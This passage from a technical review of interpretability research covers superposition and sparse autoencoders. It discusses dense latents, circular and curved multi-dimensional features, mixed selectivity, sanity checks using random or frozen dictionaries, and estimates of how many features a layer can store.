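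The nullspace latents seem to control how confident the model is. A matrix turns the final activation vector into scores for the next token, and components in certain directions contribute almost nothing to those scores. But the model first rescales the vector to a standard length, so a large component in one of these directions shrinks the others and brings the scores closer together. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the first gets a probability of 0.88; halving the scores reduces this to 0.73. Sun and colleagues found that removing one pair of these latents made the predictions more confident, as expected, and that the effect was much smaller when they held the rescaling fixed.

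Context-binding latents are hard to fit into a list of features with fixed meanings. One pair separated facts about a casino from the casino's search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one latent or the other, then asked a second language model which latent's examples were more like the continuation. For the eleven most successful pairs, its answer was uncertain in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. These directions may represent whatever topic is current, though a very abstract feature with a constant meaning could produce the same results.

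These classes cover fewer than half of the dense latents, and Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Even when the dense latents span the right subspace, their individual directions may be wrong, because the latents are so often active together that different combinations of them reconstruct the activations equally well.

Defenders of sparse packing can accept most of this, because their theory predicts that common and important features get dimensions to themselves. Even if the 105 dense latents took up 105 of Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, more than 95% would be left for sparse features. Pairing suggests that the dense latents take up closer to half that many. These numbers are a good answer to the claim that most of a layer's features are dense. They don't settle how much of the layer's computation depends on the dense features, since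 position and confidence matter on every token.

### Features that help to reconstruct one another

The toy networks treated most overlap as a source of error. Prieto and colleagues show that overlap can instead help when features are correlated. They trained the same kind of autoencoder on real text. Each feature was one of the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out common function words. It had the value 1 if the word occurred in a passage of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and 0 otherwise. The network's reading of feature $i$ is

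$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j\ne i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j + b_i\Big)$$

In the usual account, $w_i$ has a length of about 1, so the first term alone gives the right answer and the offset $b_i$ removes the other terms. But $w_i$ can also be shorter, with features that tend to occur with $i$ supplying the missing part of the answer.

Suppose that "winter" occurs in exactly those passages that contain "December" or "January", and that no passage contains both months. We can then store all three words in a plane. Give each direction a squared length of $\tfrac23$, and put "winter" 60 degrees from each month and the months 120 degrees apart. The inner product of "winter" with either month is $\tfrac13$, and that of the two months is $-\tfrac13$. For a passage with "December" and "winter", the readings without any offset are

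$$\text{December: } \tfrac23 + \tfrac13 = 1, \qquad \text{January: } -\tfrac13 + \tfrac13 = 0, \qquad \text{winter: } \tfrac13 + \tfrac23 = 1$$

All three are exactly right, and the network didn't even need the ReLU. A third of the reading for "December" comes from "winter".

This works because the possible inputs lie in a plane within the three-dimensional space of feature values. More generally, if the inputs lie in a subspace of at most $m$ dimensions, then $W^\top W$ can be the projection onto that subspace, which leaves every input unchanged. Interference then adds exactly $(1-\lVert w_i\rVert^2)f_i$ to reading $i$, the part of $f_i$ that the feature's own direction doesn't provide.

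The solution also needs smaller weights. The squared lengths of its directions add up to $m$ (2 in the example), while those of directions of length 1 add up to $d$ (3 in the example). Many networks are trained with weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, which favors this solution.

Real text fits such a subspace only approximately. If "December" occurs without "winter", the readings in the example are $\tfrac23$, $-\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac13$, so the network wrongly detects a weak "winter". A negative offset can remove the false reading, but it also lowers the correct ones. Prieto and colleagues found both mechanisms in the trained networks. "Christmas" on its own gave a reading of only 0.2, and in 81% of the test passages that contained it, the other words brought the reading closer to 1. Context mattered more for words connected with the Beatles. The network explained over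 half of their variance in context, but could hardly reconstruct them from the word alone.

This arrangement puts related words near one another. With 200 dimensions, the directions formed clusters such as sports, proper names and verbs. With 800, the clusters were weaker, but adding weight decay restored them. The months formed a circle because neighbouring months occur together more often than distant ones. Principal component analysis of the raw word data gave the same circle. A linear readout recovered the months with an $R^2$ of 0.98, even though no two of their directions were perpendicular.

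The number of available dimensions determines which of the two mechanisms the network uses. In an experiment with 12 artificial features correlated in a cycle, the network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it stored them as opposite pairs, as the toy autoencoder does with independent features. With 12, it gave each feature its own dimension.

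These results are a serious objection to treating all overlap as noise, but they don't show that most features share dimensions in this way. In one network with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words passed a test for linear recovery, while 4,073 others were recoverable only with a nonlinear readout. So even with realistic correlations, most of the recoverable words depended on filtering. The long passages also favour the constructive mechanism. Prieto and colleagues found that longer passages activate more words at once and can be described with fewer principal components. A language model's features, by contrast, vary from token to token.

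Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, argue that interpreters should treat incidental overlap, where unrelated features share dimensions to save space, differently from structural overlap, which reflects a relationship between features. In their example, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point opposite ways along a third axis. A dictionary of these five directions doesn't show which ones belong together. This criticism is fair, but the shape alone can't identify the kind of overlap, because the toy networks also produced triangles and opposite pairs for independent features.

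### Features with more than one dimension

A circle of months could still consist of twelve one-dimensional features whose directions happen to form a circle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when a feature with several dimensions is more than a collection of simpler ones. It calls a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. More exactly, the second condition is that the feature is a mixture of cases, in one of which only one part varies. A map of locations is reducible because latitude and longitude are roughly independent. A feature with a separate dimension for each dog breed is reducible because a dog has only one breed. A feature that takes values all round a circle meets neither condition. Its coordinates, $\cos\theta$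 and $\sin\theta$, aren't independent, because if one is 1 the other has to be 0, and both are nonzero for most angles.

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for such features. They grouped latents with similar directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and measured how close the result came to splitting into simpler features. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, ranked from least to most reducible, the days of the week came 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. All three groups formed circles with the items in order.

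The researchers then tested whether models use these circles by asking questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. The researchers moved the activation at the word "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation vector, so the circle is enough to supply the day for this calculation. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 and 10 questions correctly, so having a circle doesn't mean that a model can calculate with it.

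The researchers also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle. They conclude that Mistral uses the circle as a single two-dimensional feature. But seven detectors, each with the direction of one day, would behave in much the same way, because the angle determines which detector responds most strongly. Better evidence is that "very early on Monday" lay towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. Separate on/off features for days would not obviously produce these intermediate positions.

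Prieto and colleagues propose a test for whether a circle or a map reflects a calculation. If the items are uncorrelated in the data, compression can't explain the arrangement. They trained a network to predict which of eight compass directions one American city lies in from another. No pair of cities occurred twice, yet linear probes predicted the coordinates of cities left out of the probes' training with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Keeping only the two coordinate dimensions lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 93.2%, and removing them lowered it to 22.4%. The network had evidently learned the coordinates because the task required them, whereas the month circle in the word data can be explained without such a requirement.

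Curved features can occupy still more dimensions. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters are already on the line. The average activation vectors for 150 different character counts lie along a curve that twists through six dimensions, which account for 95% of their variance. A single direction could represent the count, but it would need a very large range to keep 150 neighbouring values distinct, and 150 perpendicular directions would take up too many dimensions. Removing the six-dimensional subspace greatly raised the model's loss only where the next token was a line break, and replacing one count's position with another's changed whether the model broke the line.

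The curved shape also helps with the calculation. Another curve represents the line width, and an attention head (one unit of a layer's attention part) rotates one curve to match the other. A linear operation could not do this if the count lay along a single straight line. Before the rotation, matching positions on the two curves have a cosine of only about 0.25 in the residual stream. Afterward, each count lines up almost perfectly with a width slightly larger than itself, so the head responds when the end of the line is near. Several heads with different offsets together measure the remaining space more precisely.

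The same study also supports the sparse view. Ten latents cover the counting curve, each active over a limited range of counts. Two or three neighbouring latents are active at a time, and their combination follows the curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction. Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as complementary descriptions. The latents led them to the mechanism, and dictionaries of other sizes contained similar families of latents. But the researchers also describe a "complexity tax", because the sparse description needs many pieces and interactions to describe what a single curve can.

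The number of latents that a dictionary splits a curve into depends on the dictionary's size as well as the curve. Suppose a dictionary must represent points on a circle with one active latent at a time. With ten evenly spaced directions, the worst point is 18 degrees from the nearest one, so its best reconstruction misses $\sin^2 18°$, or 9.5%, of its squared length. Twenty directions reduce this to 2.4%, and forty to 0.6%. A larger dictionary can therefore keep adding latents and improving its reconstruction without finding any new features. If two latents can be active at once, a few directions reconstruct every point exactly.

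Engels and colleagues keep most of the sparse hypothesis. In their revised version, an activation vector is the sum of many rarely active features, each of which may have a few dimensions rather than one. They found few interpretable examples of multi-dimensional features, and couldn't say whether their method had missed others or few exist. The circles and curves therefore count more against the assumption that features are one-dimensional than the assumption that they are rarely active. An exception is the count of characters in a line, which Gurnee and colleagues describe as densely active.

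### The part that sparse dictionaries do not reconstruct

If activations were sums of rare features and nothing else, a large enough dictionary should reconstruct them almost perfectly. The usual scores can suggest that this has happened. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of ten language models, a single direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. An SAE reconstructs this direction almost exactly, which hides its errors elsewhere. If $s$ is the direction's share of the variance, the unexplained fraction is

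$$U_{\text{total}} = s\,U_{\text{main}} + (1-s)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

In Qwen 2.5 7B, the remaining share of the variance, $1-s$, is about 0.0011. The SAE left 33% of that share unexplained, which is about 0.04% of the total variance, so its overall score was 99.96%.

A direction with this much variance need not be active on most inputs. Much of the variance comes from huge values at a few positions, especially the first token of a text. Leaving out the first token reduced the direction's share of variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen.

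Across the models, SAEs with 64 active latents left 12% to 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. This is a large remainder, but some of it is due to the setup. When Delisle and Tan removed the main direction before training and added it back afterwards, the error in Qwen fell by a third, from 33% to about 22%. In the other models they tested, it fell by 0.8% to 4.9%. Their dictionaries were also small, at four times the layer's width, and were trained on only 5 million tokens, so they could not have learned very rare features. The SAEs still reconstructed the activations better than principal component analysis with 64 components, even when the components were selected separately for each input. This is evidence of some sparse structure in the part the SAEs captured.

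The remainder also has a pattern. Delisle and Tan cite *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) for the finding that much of the error $h - \hat h$ is linearly predictable from the activation vector $h$, using a fitted matrix. A missing dense feature would produce such errors. If its direction $w$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others, the error is $(w\cdot h)\,w$, a linear function of $h$. But a missing sparse feature with a perpendicular direction would also produce them, and so would shrinkage. In the earlier example where the L1 penalty turned a coefficient of 1 into 0.9, the error is exactly a tenth of the activation vector, even though nothing is missing from the dictionary.

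*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) gives some reason to think that missing features explain part of the SAE error. In Gemma 2 9B, SAEs trained only on clinical text left less error than general-purpose ones, and a smaller share of that error was linearly predictable. If the predictable part were a fixed dense component that no sparse dictionary could represent, narrowing the data should not have helped so much. But clinical text is also less varied, so this comparison can't rule out a dense component in the remaining error.

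### Mixed selectivity

Neuroscientists have a separate argument for codes in which each neuron responds to several things. Suppose a task has two properties, $x$ and $y$, each 0 or 1, and one neuron represents each property. There are 16 ways to divide the four possible conditions into "respond" and "don't respond", and a linear readout with a threshold can produce 14 of them. As with Thorpe's compositional code, the readout cannot respond only when exactly one property is present, or only when both or neither are. Adding a neuron that computes $xy$ makes all 16 possible. For example, $x + y - 2xy$ is 1 when exactly one property is present and 0 otherwise.

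The third neuron lifts the four points out of the plane. In general, if the activity patterns for $c$ conditions span $c-1$ dimensions (the most they can once their average is subtracted), a linear readout can produce all $2^c$ binary classifications of the conditions. The mixing has to be nonlinear, because a neuron that computes $x+y$ leaves the points in a plane.

Rigotti and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. Many neurons responded to nonlinear mixtures of the task's properties, which gave the population's activity a high dimension. This dimension collapsed when the monkeys made mistakes. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that the extra dimensions matter for behaviour, and a list that gave each neuron a single meaning would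 leave them out.

This argument is weaker as a case for dense codes, because the extra neuron is sparser than the two it joins. If the four conditions are equally common, $x$ and $y$ are each active half the time, but $xy$ is active only a quarter of the time. Thorpe's local code also allows every classification and is as sparse as possible, although it generalises poorly.

When neurons respond to a combination of several stimuli, this mixing can make the individual stimuli harder to recover. Orhan and Ma (2015), in *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli*, found that some common forms of mixing harm recovery more than a large drop in response strength or a large rise in noise. The harm grows with the number of stimuli, and differences in how individual neurons mix the stimuli reduce it only partly.

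A small linear example shows how large the cost can be. Let two neurons have the responses

$$r_1 = a s_1 + b s_2 + \text{noise}, \qquad r_2 = b s_1 + a s_2 + \text{noise}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the strengths of two stimuli and each noise term is independent with variance $\sigma^2$. The best unbiased linear estimate of $s_1$ has variance

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{a^2+b^2}{(a^2-b^2)^2}$$

Without mixing ($a=1$, $b=0$), the variance is $\sigma^2$. With $a=0.75$ and $b=0.25$ it is $2.5\sigma^2$, and with $a=0.6$ and $b=0.4$ it is $13\sigma^2$. But if it is known that only the first stimulus is present, the readout no longer has to separate the two, and the variance in the last case falls from $13\sigma^2$ to $1.9\sigma^2$.

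## The case that sparse features come from the method or from accidents of training

Much of the evidence about learned codes comes from neurons that respond to several features and from dictionaries with interpretable latents. Skeptics doubt that either shows that a network stores sparse features together because it has too few dimensions to separate them. Features can land on the same neuron by chance even when the network has enough dimensions, and SAEs produce interpretable latents even from untrained networks.

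### Features that share a neuron by accident

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, describe how features can end up on one neuron although each could have its own. They call this incidental polysemanticity. Their model resembles the toy autoencoder, but it has at least as many neurons as features ($m \ge d$) and no offsets. Each training input contains exactly one feature, with the value 1. Training minimises

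$$L = \sum_i \Big[ (1 - \lVert w_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{j \ne i} \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j)^2 + \lambda \sum_k |w_{ik}| \Big]$$

The first term is the error in reading feature $i$ itself, and the second adds up the false readings of other features. The third is an L1 penalty on the neurons' activations, which are the entries of $w_i$ when only feature $i$ is active.

Leave the false readings aside for a moment. Under gradient descent, the size of feature $i$'s weight on neuron $k$ then changes at the rate

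$$4(1 - \lVert w_i\rVert^2)\,|w_{ik}| - \lambda$$

The upward push is proportional to the weight, while the downward push is the same for every weight. Suppose $\lVert w_i\rVert^2 = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.04$. A weight of 0.3 grows at a rate of 0.08, and a weight of 0.05 shrinks at a rate of 0.02. As the direction's length approaches 1, the upward push weakens and more weights start to shrink, until only one neuron is left, usually the one that happened to start with the largest weight.

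Two features sometimes have the same winning neuron. If their weights on it have the same sign, $w_i \cdot w_j$ is positive, and the penalty on false readings shrinks the smaller weight. If the signs are opposite, the product is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero, so no penalty pushes the features onto separate neurons. For example, the neuron may then be positive for dogs and negative for airplanes, and the loss is no higher than if each had its own neuron.

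We can estimate how often this happens. Two features have their largest starting weights on the same neuron with probability $1/m$, and those weights have opposite signs half the time. There are $d(d-1)/2$ pairs of features, so the expected number of shared neurons is about

$$\frac{d(d-1)}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{2m} \approx \frac{d^2}{4m}$$

For 256 features, this gives 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 and four in a layer of 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks over this range of widths, and the number of shared neurons fell roughly as predicted. Doubling the width only halves the expected number of accidents, so a layer would need over 16,000 neurons for its 256 features to bring that number below one. Finding polysemantic neurons in a wide layer therefore doesn't show that the layer has too few neurons to give each feature its own.

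Shi and colleagues note that noise can preserve these accidents in place of the penalty, and that the effect also appears in trained models. But the simple model is a limited explanation of what people find in language models. Its features never occur together, so sharing a neuron does no harm. If they did occur together, they would cancel on the shared neuron, and training might separate them. The model also puts at most two features on a neuron, one for each sign. This mechanism doesn't explain why the neurons that jointly detect "social security" in the Pythia models each respond to many unrelated phrases.

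Counting a neuron's meanings can also mislead. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that when a neuron activates for several concepts, the inputs may share a word form. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money may look polysemantic even though it only detects the word. This confound can't explain the neuron that responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", which have no word in common.

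### Dictionaries for untrained networks

A dictionary fitted to a network with random weights can't find anything the network has learned, so it makes a good control. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each dictionary had 64 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions, with 32 active per token. They compared five versions of each model:

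| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | trained |
| Fully randomised | random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | random but fixed |
| Step 0 | as they were before training | as they were before training |
| Control | trained | new random vector each time a token occurs |

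For 100 latents per dictionary, a language model wrote a description of the text that activated each one. A model was then given examples with certain tokens marked and judged, from the description alone, whether the marked tokens activated the latent. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the accuracy curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. Randomised versions of the smallest model scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and randomised versions narrowed as models grew. Explained variance also looked much more similar between trained and randomised versions than between either and the control. Training some of the dictionaries on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave the same pattern.

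The latents themselves were less alike. One latent in layer 20 of a fully randomised model was active on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Such a latent is easy to describe correctly, but it only identifies a token. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over tokens. The entropy is 0 bits if all the activity falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. It rose from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in randomised ones. Only the trained models had latents that were active on many different tokens and still easy to describe. The average interpretability score does not show this difference.

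### Sparse structure in the input

There is a good reason why an SAE finds readable latents in a random transformer. Each token has a fixed embedding, the vocabulary contains far more tokens than the layer has dimensions, and only one token occurs at each position. The input is therefore already a sparse code with overlapping directions. Multiplying it by a random matrix $R$ gives

$$Rh = \sum_i f_i\,(R w_i)$$

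The directions change, but each feature keeps its value, so the code is as sparse as before. The control gives the same token a different vector each time, which destroys this structure and explains why its latents are hard to describe.

Inheritance probably isn't the full explanation. Heap and colleagues made artificial data with 512 features in 256 dimensions, about five of them active at once, and passed it through a small random network with a ReLU. They did the same with Gaussian noise, which has no sparse features. Before the network, an SAE needed far fewer active latents to reconstruct the artificial data than to reconstruct the noise with the same accuracy. After the network, the difference was much smaller. The network's outputs were fairly sparse for both inputs, so some apparent sparsity may come from the architecture alone. The experiment doesn't show how much each explanation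 contributes in a random transformer.

If the sparse structure comes from the input, the SAE has described something real about the activations, but not something the network learned. If random layers make any input look sparse, even a good sparse description is weak evidence of features.

### Supervised tests of trained and random models

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison with some of the tests in SAEBench. They trained TopK dictionaries of about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of the trained Pythia-1B and of its step-0 version, using 100 million tokens for each. Dictionaries from the trained model were only slightly easier to describe, but they did much better on tests that start from named concepts.

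In one test, a probe is used to detect a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, from a few latents. In another, a classifier has learned to rely on gender when predicting a person's profession, and the experimenter tries to remove that bias by switching off latents related to gender. Dictionaries from the trained model did much better on both tests than those from the random model, which did about as well as individual dimensions of the residual stream, or worse.

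Some of this advantage comes from the model rather than the dictionary. A probe on the residual stream itself was 94% accurate in the trained model and 84% in the random one. The random model's figure is surprisingly high, presumably because the words in a text reveal a lot about its topic or language before any learned processing. The random model did better on a further test, which measures whether switching off the latents for one class harms only that class's probe. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into that result, since probes on the random model are less accurate to begin with.

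The difference between trained and random models is clearer in chess. Heap and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. They suggest that language concepts often correspond to rare words, which a random network preserves, whereas useful chess concepts need not be rare in the input. This fits the idea that random transformers mostly pass on what the text already contains.

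### Known features and high reconstruction scores

A trained network can still yield a misleading dictionary. To find out how often, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, each activated independently, with about 20 active at a time. They trained SAEs of four designs on these activations, giving each SAE the correct number of latents (3,200) and the correct target for active latents (20). They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine above 0.8 with it.

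When every feature was equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found three of the 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to find them.

The experimenters drew each feature's probability between $10^{-5.5}$ and $10^{-1.2}$, evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the features ranged from very rare to common, as they probably do in language. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so a dictionary can explain much of the variance without recovering the rest.

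A rough calculation shows why reconstruction needs so little knowledge of the true directions. In 100 dimensions, the nearest of 3,200 random directions to a given vector has a cosine of about 0.35, so it accounts for about 12% of the squared length. If we subtract that part and repeat with the remainder until we have used 20 directions, about $0.88^{20}$, or 8%, of the squared length is left. An SAE can't search step by step like this, but a large dictionary gives it many ways to approximate a vector.

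The artificial problem is harder than it may look, which limits what we can infer from it about language models. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, the signal-to-noise formula for overlapping features puts an active feature's reading at only $\sqrt{100/20} \approx 2.2$ times the standard deviation of the cross-talk. About 40 of the inactive features would then read higher than a typical active one. With 160 features active in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the ratio would be 3.8. Real features are also correlated, and Korznikov and colleagues expect this to make recovery even harder. They found the same ranking on a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features, where TopK again matched the true directions best.

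### Dictionaries with random parts

For real activations, nobody knows the correct features, so Korznikov and colleagues handicapped the dictionary. Their main experiment used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens of web text. They trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted kinds:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, and only the encoder learns.
- A soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.
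- A frozen encoder keeps random readout vectors, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The table gives the scores for BatchTopK with 160 active latents. The probing tests predict a concept from the one or five latents that best predict it, and guessing scores 0.5. The editing test swaps latents between words. For example, it swaps latents between "Paris" and "Tokyo" to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it associates with the city.

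| Score | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Interpretability scores were also close, averaging 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one over 200 latents from each dictionary.

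These results undermine the use of such scores as proof that a dictionary has found a network's features. But no single restricted dictionary matches the trained SAE on every score. They match it only if the best restricted version is chosen for each score. The frozen decoder does well at probing with one latent, but leaves almost three times as much variance unexplained as the trained SAE. The soft-frozen decoder does well at editing and interpretability, but loses much of the advantage in probing with five latents.

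The editing score averages two tests, whether the intended fact changes and whether other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing fails the first and passes the second, which gives it a score of about 0.5, so the frozen decoder's 0.55 is poor. At layer 19 of the same model, the trained SAE scored 0.51 and the restricted ones 0.49 to 0.51. None of them did much editing, so we can learn little from their agreement.

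Korznikov and colleagues tested the differences across two designs and three layers, including one in Llama 3 8B, with three random seeds per setting. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and in 20 of 30 for editing. Three seeds are too few to treat the remaining comparisons as evidence of equal performance.

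### How random a nearly frozen dictionary is

The soft-frozen result is the most striking, so it matters how much that dictionary can learn. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has a chance below $10^{-315}$ of having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 starting directions. They conclude that the dictionary must combine nearly random directions rather than find features.

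The calculation rules out close alignment, but not partial alignment. Suppose a latent's starting direction $r$ is perpendicular to a feature's direction $w$, as random directions in 2,304 dimensions nearly are. The latent can move to

$$0.8\,r + 0.6\,w$$

which still has a cosine of 0.8 with its start and now has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. The encoder is free to learn as well, so it can detect the feature properly even if the decoder writes it back inaccurately. Interpretability depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, so a high score is less surprising than the name "frozen" suggests.

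A stricter limit of 0.95 allows a cosine of at most about 0.31 with a perpendicular feature. Under this limit, explained variance fell to 0.69, but probing with one latent still scored 0.64 and editing scored 0.68. Partial alignment is therefore a less convincing explanation for the probing and editing scores.

The frozen encoder is a better test of random latents because training doesn't change which inputs a latent responds to, except through the threshold. Only about 30% of its latents reached an interpretability score of 0.7. Its probing score of 0.64 is still well above chance, but Korznikov and colleagues attribute such scores partly to the number of latents, since a few among tens of thousands of random latents will correlate with almost any concept.

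Even ordinary training may leave directions close to where they started. In one JumpReLU run, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most directions had barely changed. After 10% of training, many still had a cosine similarity near 0.8 with their random initial directions.

### Latents that the objective creates

SAE training can also produce latents that mix features the network represents separately. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and both have the value 1. Separate latents reconstruct the vector with coefficients that add up to 2. A latent halfway between the two directions gives the same reconstruction with a single coefficient of $\sqrt2$, about 1.41, so both an L1 penalty and a limit on active latents favour adding it. This can happen even if the network doesn't store the pair as a unit or make the features share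 any dimensions.

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that what matters is how often two features are active together, not whether they are correlated. Two independent features can be active together often enough to matter if both are common. The paper attributes both splitting, where several latents represent parts of one feature, and hedging, where a latent mixes in part of another feature, to the combined demand for accuracy and sparsity. It predicts that both can occur in small dictionaries as well as large ones.

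### Different seeds

If a dictionary contains a network's own features, retraining the dictionary from different random weights should produce the same features. But Korznikov and colleagues cite a paper by Paulo and Belrose (2025) titled *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. The usual scores don't reveal such disagreement. Across three seeds, the explained variance of fully trained BatchTopK dictionaries in Gemma had a standard deviation of only 0.001.

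Dictionaries can score fairly well even when they have almost no directions in common. Take two soft-frozen dictionaries with the limit of 0.95 and different random starts. The closest pair of starting directions, one from each dictionary, is about 82 degrees apart. Each direction can turn by at most 18 degrees, so any two final directions, one from each dictionary, are at least 46 degrees apart, which means their cosine is at most about 0.7. Such dictionaries still explain 69% of the variance and score 0.68 on editing.

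Defenders can reply that the subspaces are stable even if the directions within them aren't. For example, three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees in a plane can reconstruct every point in it exactly, with two active at a time. Latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees can do the same, although no direction in one set has a cosine above 0.5 with any in the other. Two training runs that differed only in seed and returned these dictionaries would have no latents in common but would recover the same plane.

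Korznikov and colleagues answer that people label and steer latents one at a time, so a dictionary whose latents are only meaningful in groups would undermine that practice. This is a good point about how researchers use SAEs, but it doesn't show that the groups are meaningless. They also offer probing with five latents as a partial test of groups. The best restricted dictionaries came within 3% to 8% of the trained ones, but the soft-frozen one in the table fell from 0.85 to 0.72. Five latents that predict a label also needn't span the same subspace from one seed to the next, and testing whether they do would require comparing the subspaces directly.

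It is unclear how much training on more data would help. It should help with very rare features, whose latents may otherwise depend heavily on the random initialization. It wouldn't help with the plane, where both dictionaries are already perfect. Karvonen and colleagues found that many scores reached most of their final value after 50 million of 500 million tokens, but a score can level off while the directions are still changing.

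### What a weak test can rule out

If a score hardly changes when we randomise the network or freeze part of the dictionary, we can't infer learned features from a high score, but the features may still be there. Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues both draw this limited conclusion, and present their results as criticism of the evaluation rather than of SAEs in general.

Skeptics are therefore right to reject several common inferences. Polysemantic neurons don't show that a layer lacks capacity, high explained variance doesn't show that a dictionary has the right directions, and a latent that is easy to interpret may only reflect a token in the input.

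This explanation works less well as a general account of learned codes. Chance doesn't explain why toy networks start sharing dimensions when features become rare, since the experimenters varied only the sparsity and kept the version with the lowest loss. Random weights also can't explain why moving an activation around the circle of weekdays changes a model's answer to a question about days. Sparse autoencoders also recover more named concepts from trained models than from random ones.

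Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three restricted versions of any new dictionary on the same data and reporting the gap on each score separately. A large gap would show that the learned parts of the dictionary contribute something that random ones don't, but not that each latent matches a feature.

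## How many features can be read back, and by what readout

A dictionary with good scores may still have missed a network's features, but we can work out how many features a layer could hold without fitting a dictionary. Published answers range from roughly the square root of the width to an exponentially large number. They seldom contradict one another, because they count different things or allow different readouts. To compare them, we use a layer with $m = 4{,}096$ dimensions, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, and $d = 100{,}000$ features. We assume that $k = 50$ features are active at once, each with the value 1, so a given feature is active on one input in 2,000.

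### Directions, messages and features

The exponential answers usually count nearly orthogonal directions. Suppose we make $N$ random directions by setting each of their $m$ entries to $1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that two such directions overlap by more than $\mu$ with probability at most $2e^{-m\mu^2/2}$. There are fewer than $N^2/2$ pairs, so a set with no overlap above $\mu$ exists whenever

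$$N \le e^{m\mu^2/4}$$

With 4,096 dimensions and $\mu = 0.2$, this allows about $6 \times 10^{17}$ directions. Shi and colleagues attribute such counts to constructions based on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result about preserving distances in fewer dimensions.

The limit on $\mu$ applies to pairs of directions, but a reading adds up the overlaps with every active feature. If 50 of these $6 \times 10^{17}$ random directions were active at once, about 17 billion of the inactive features would have readings above 0.6. This readout therefore could not separate active features from inactive ones, even though the directions would fit in the layer.

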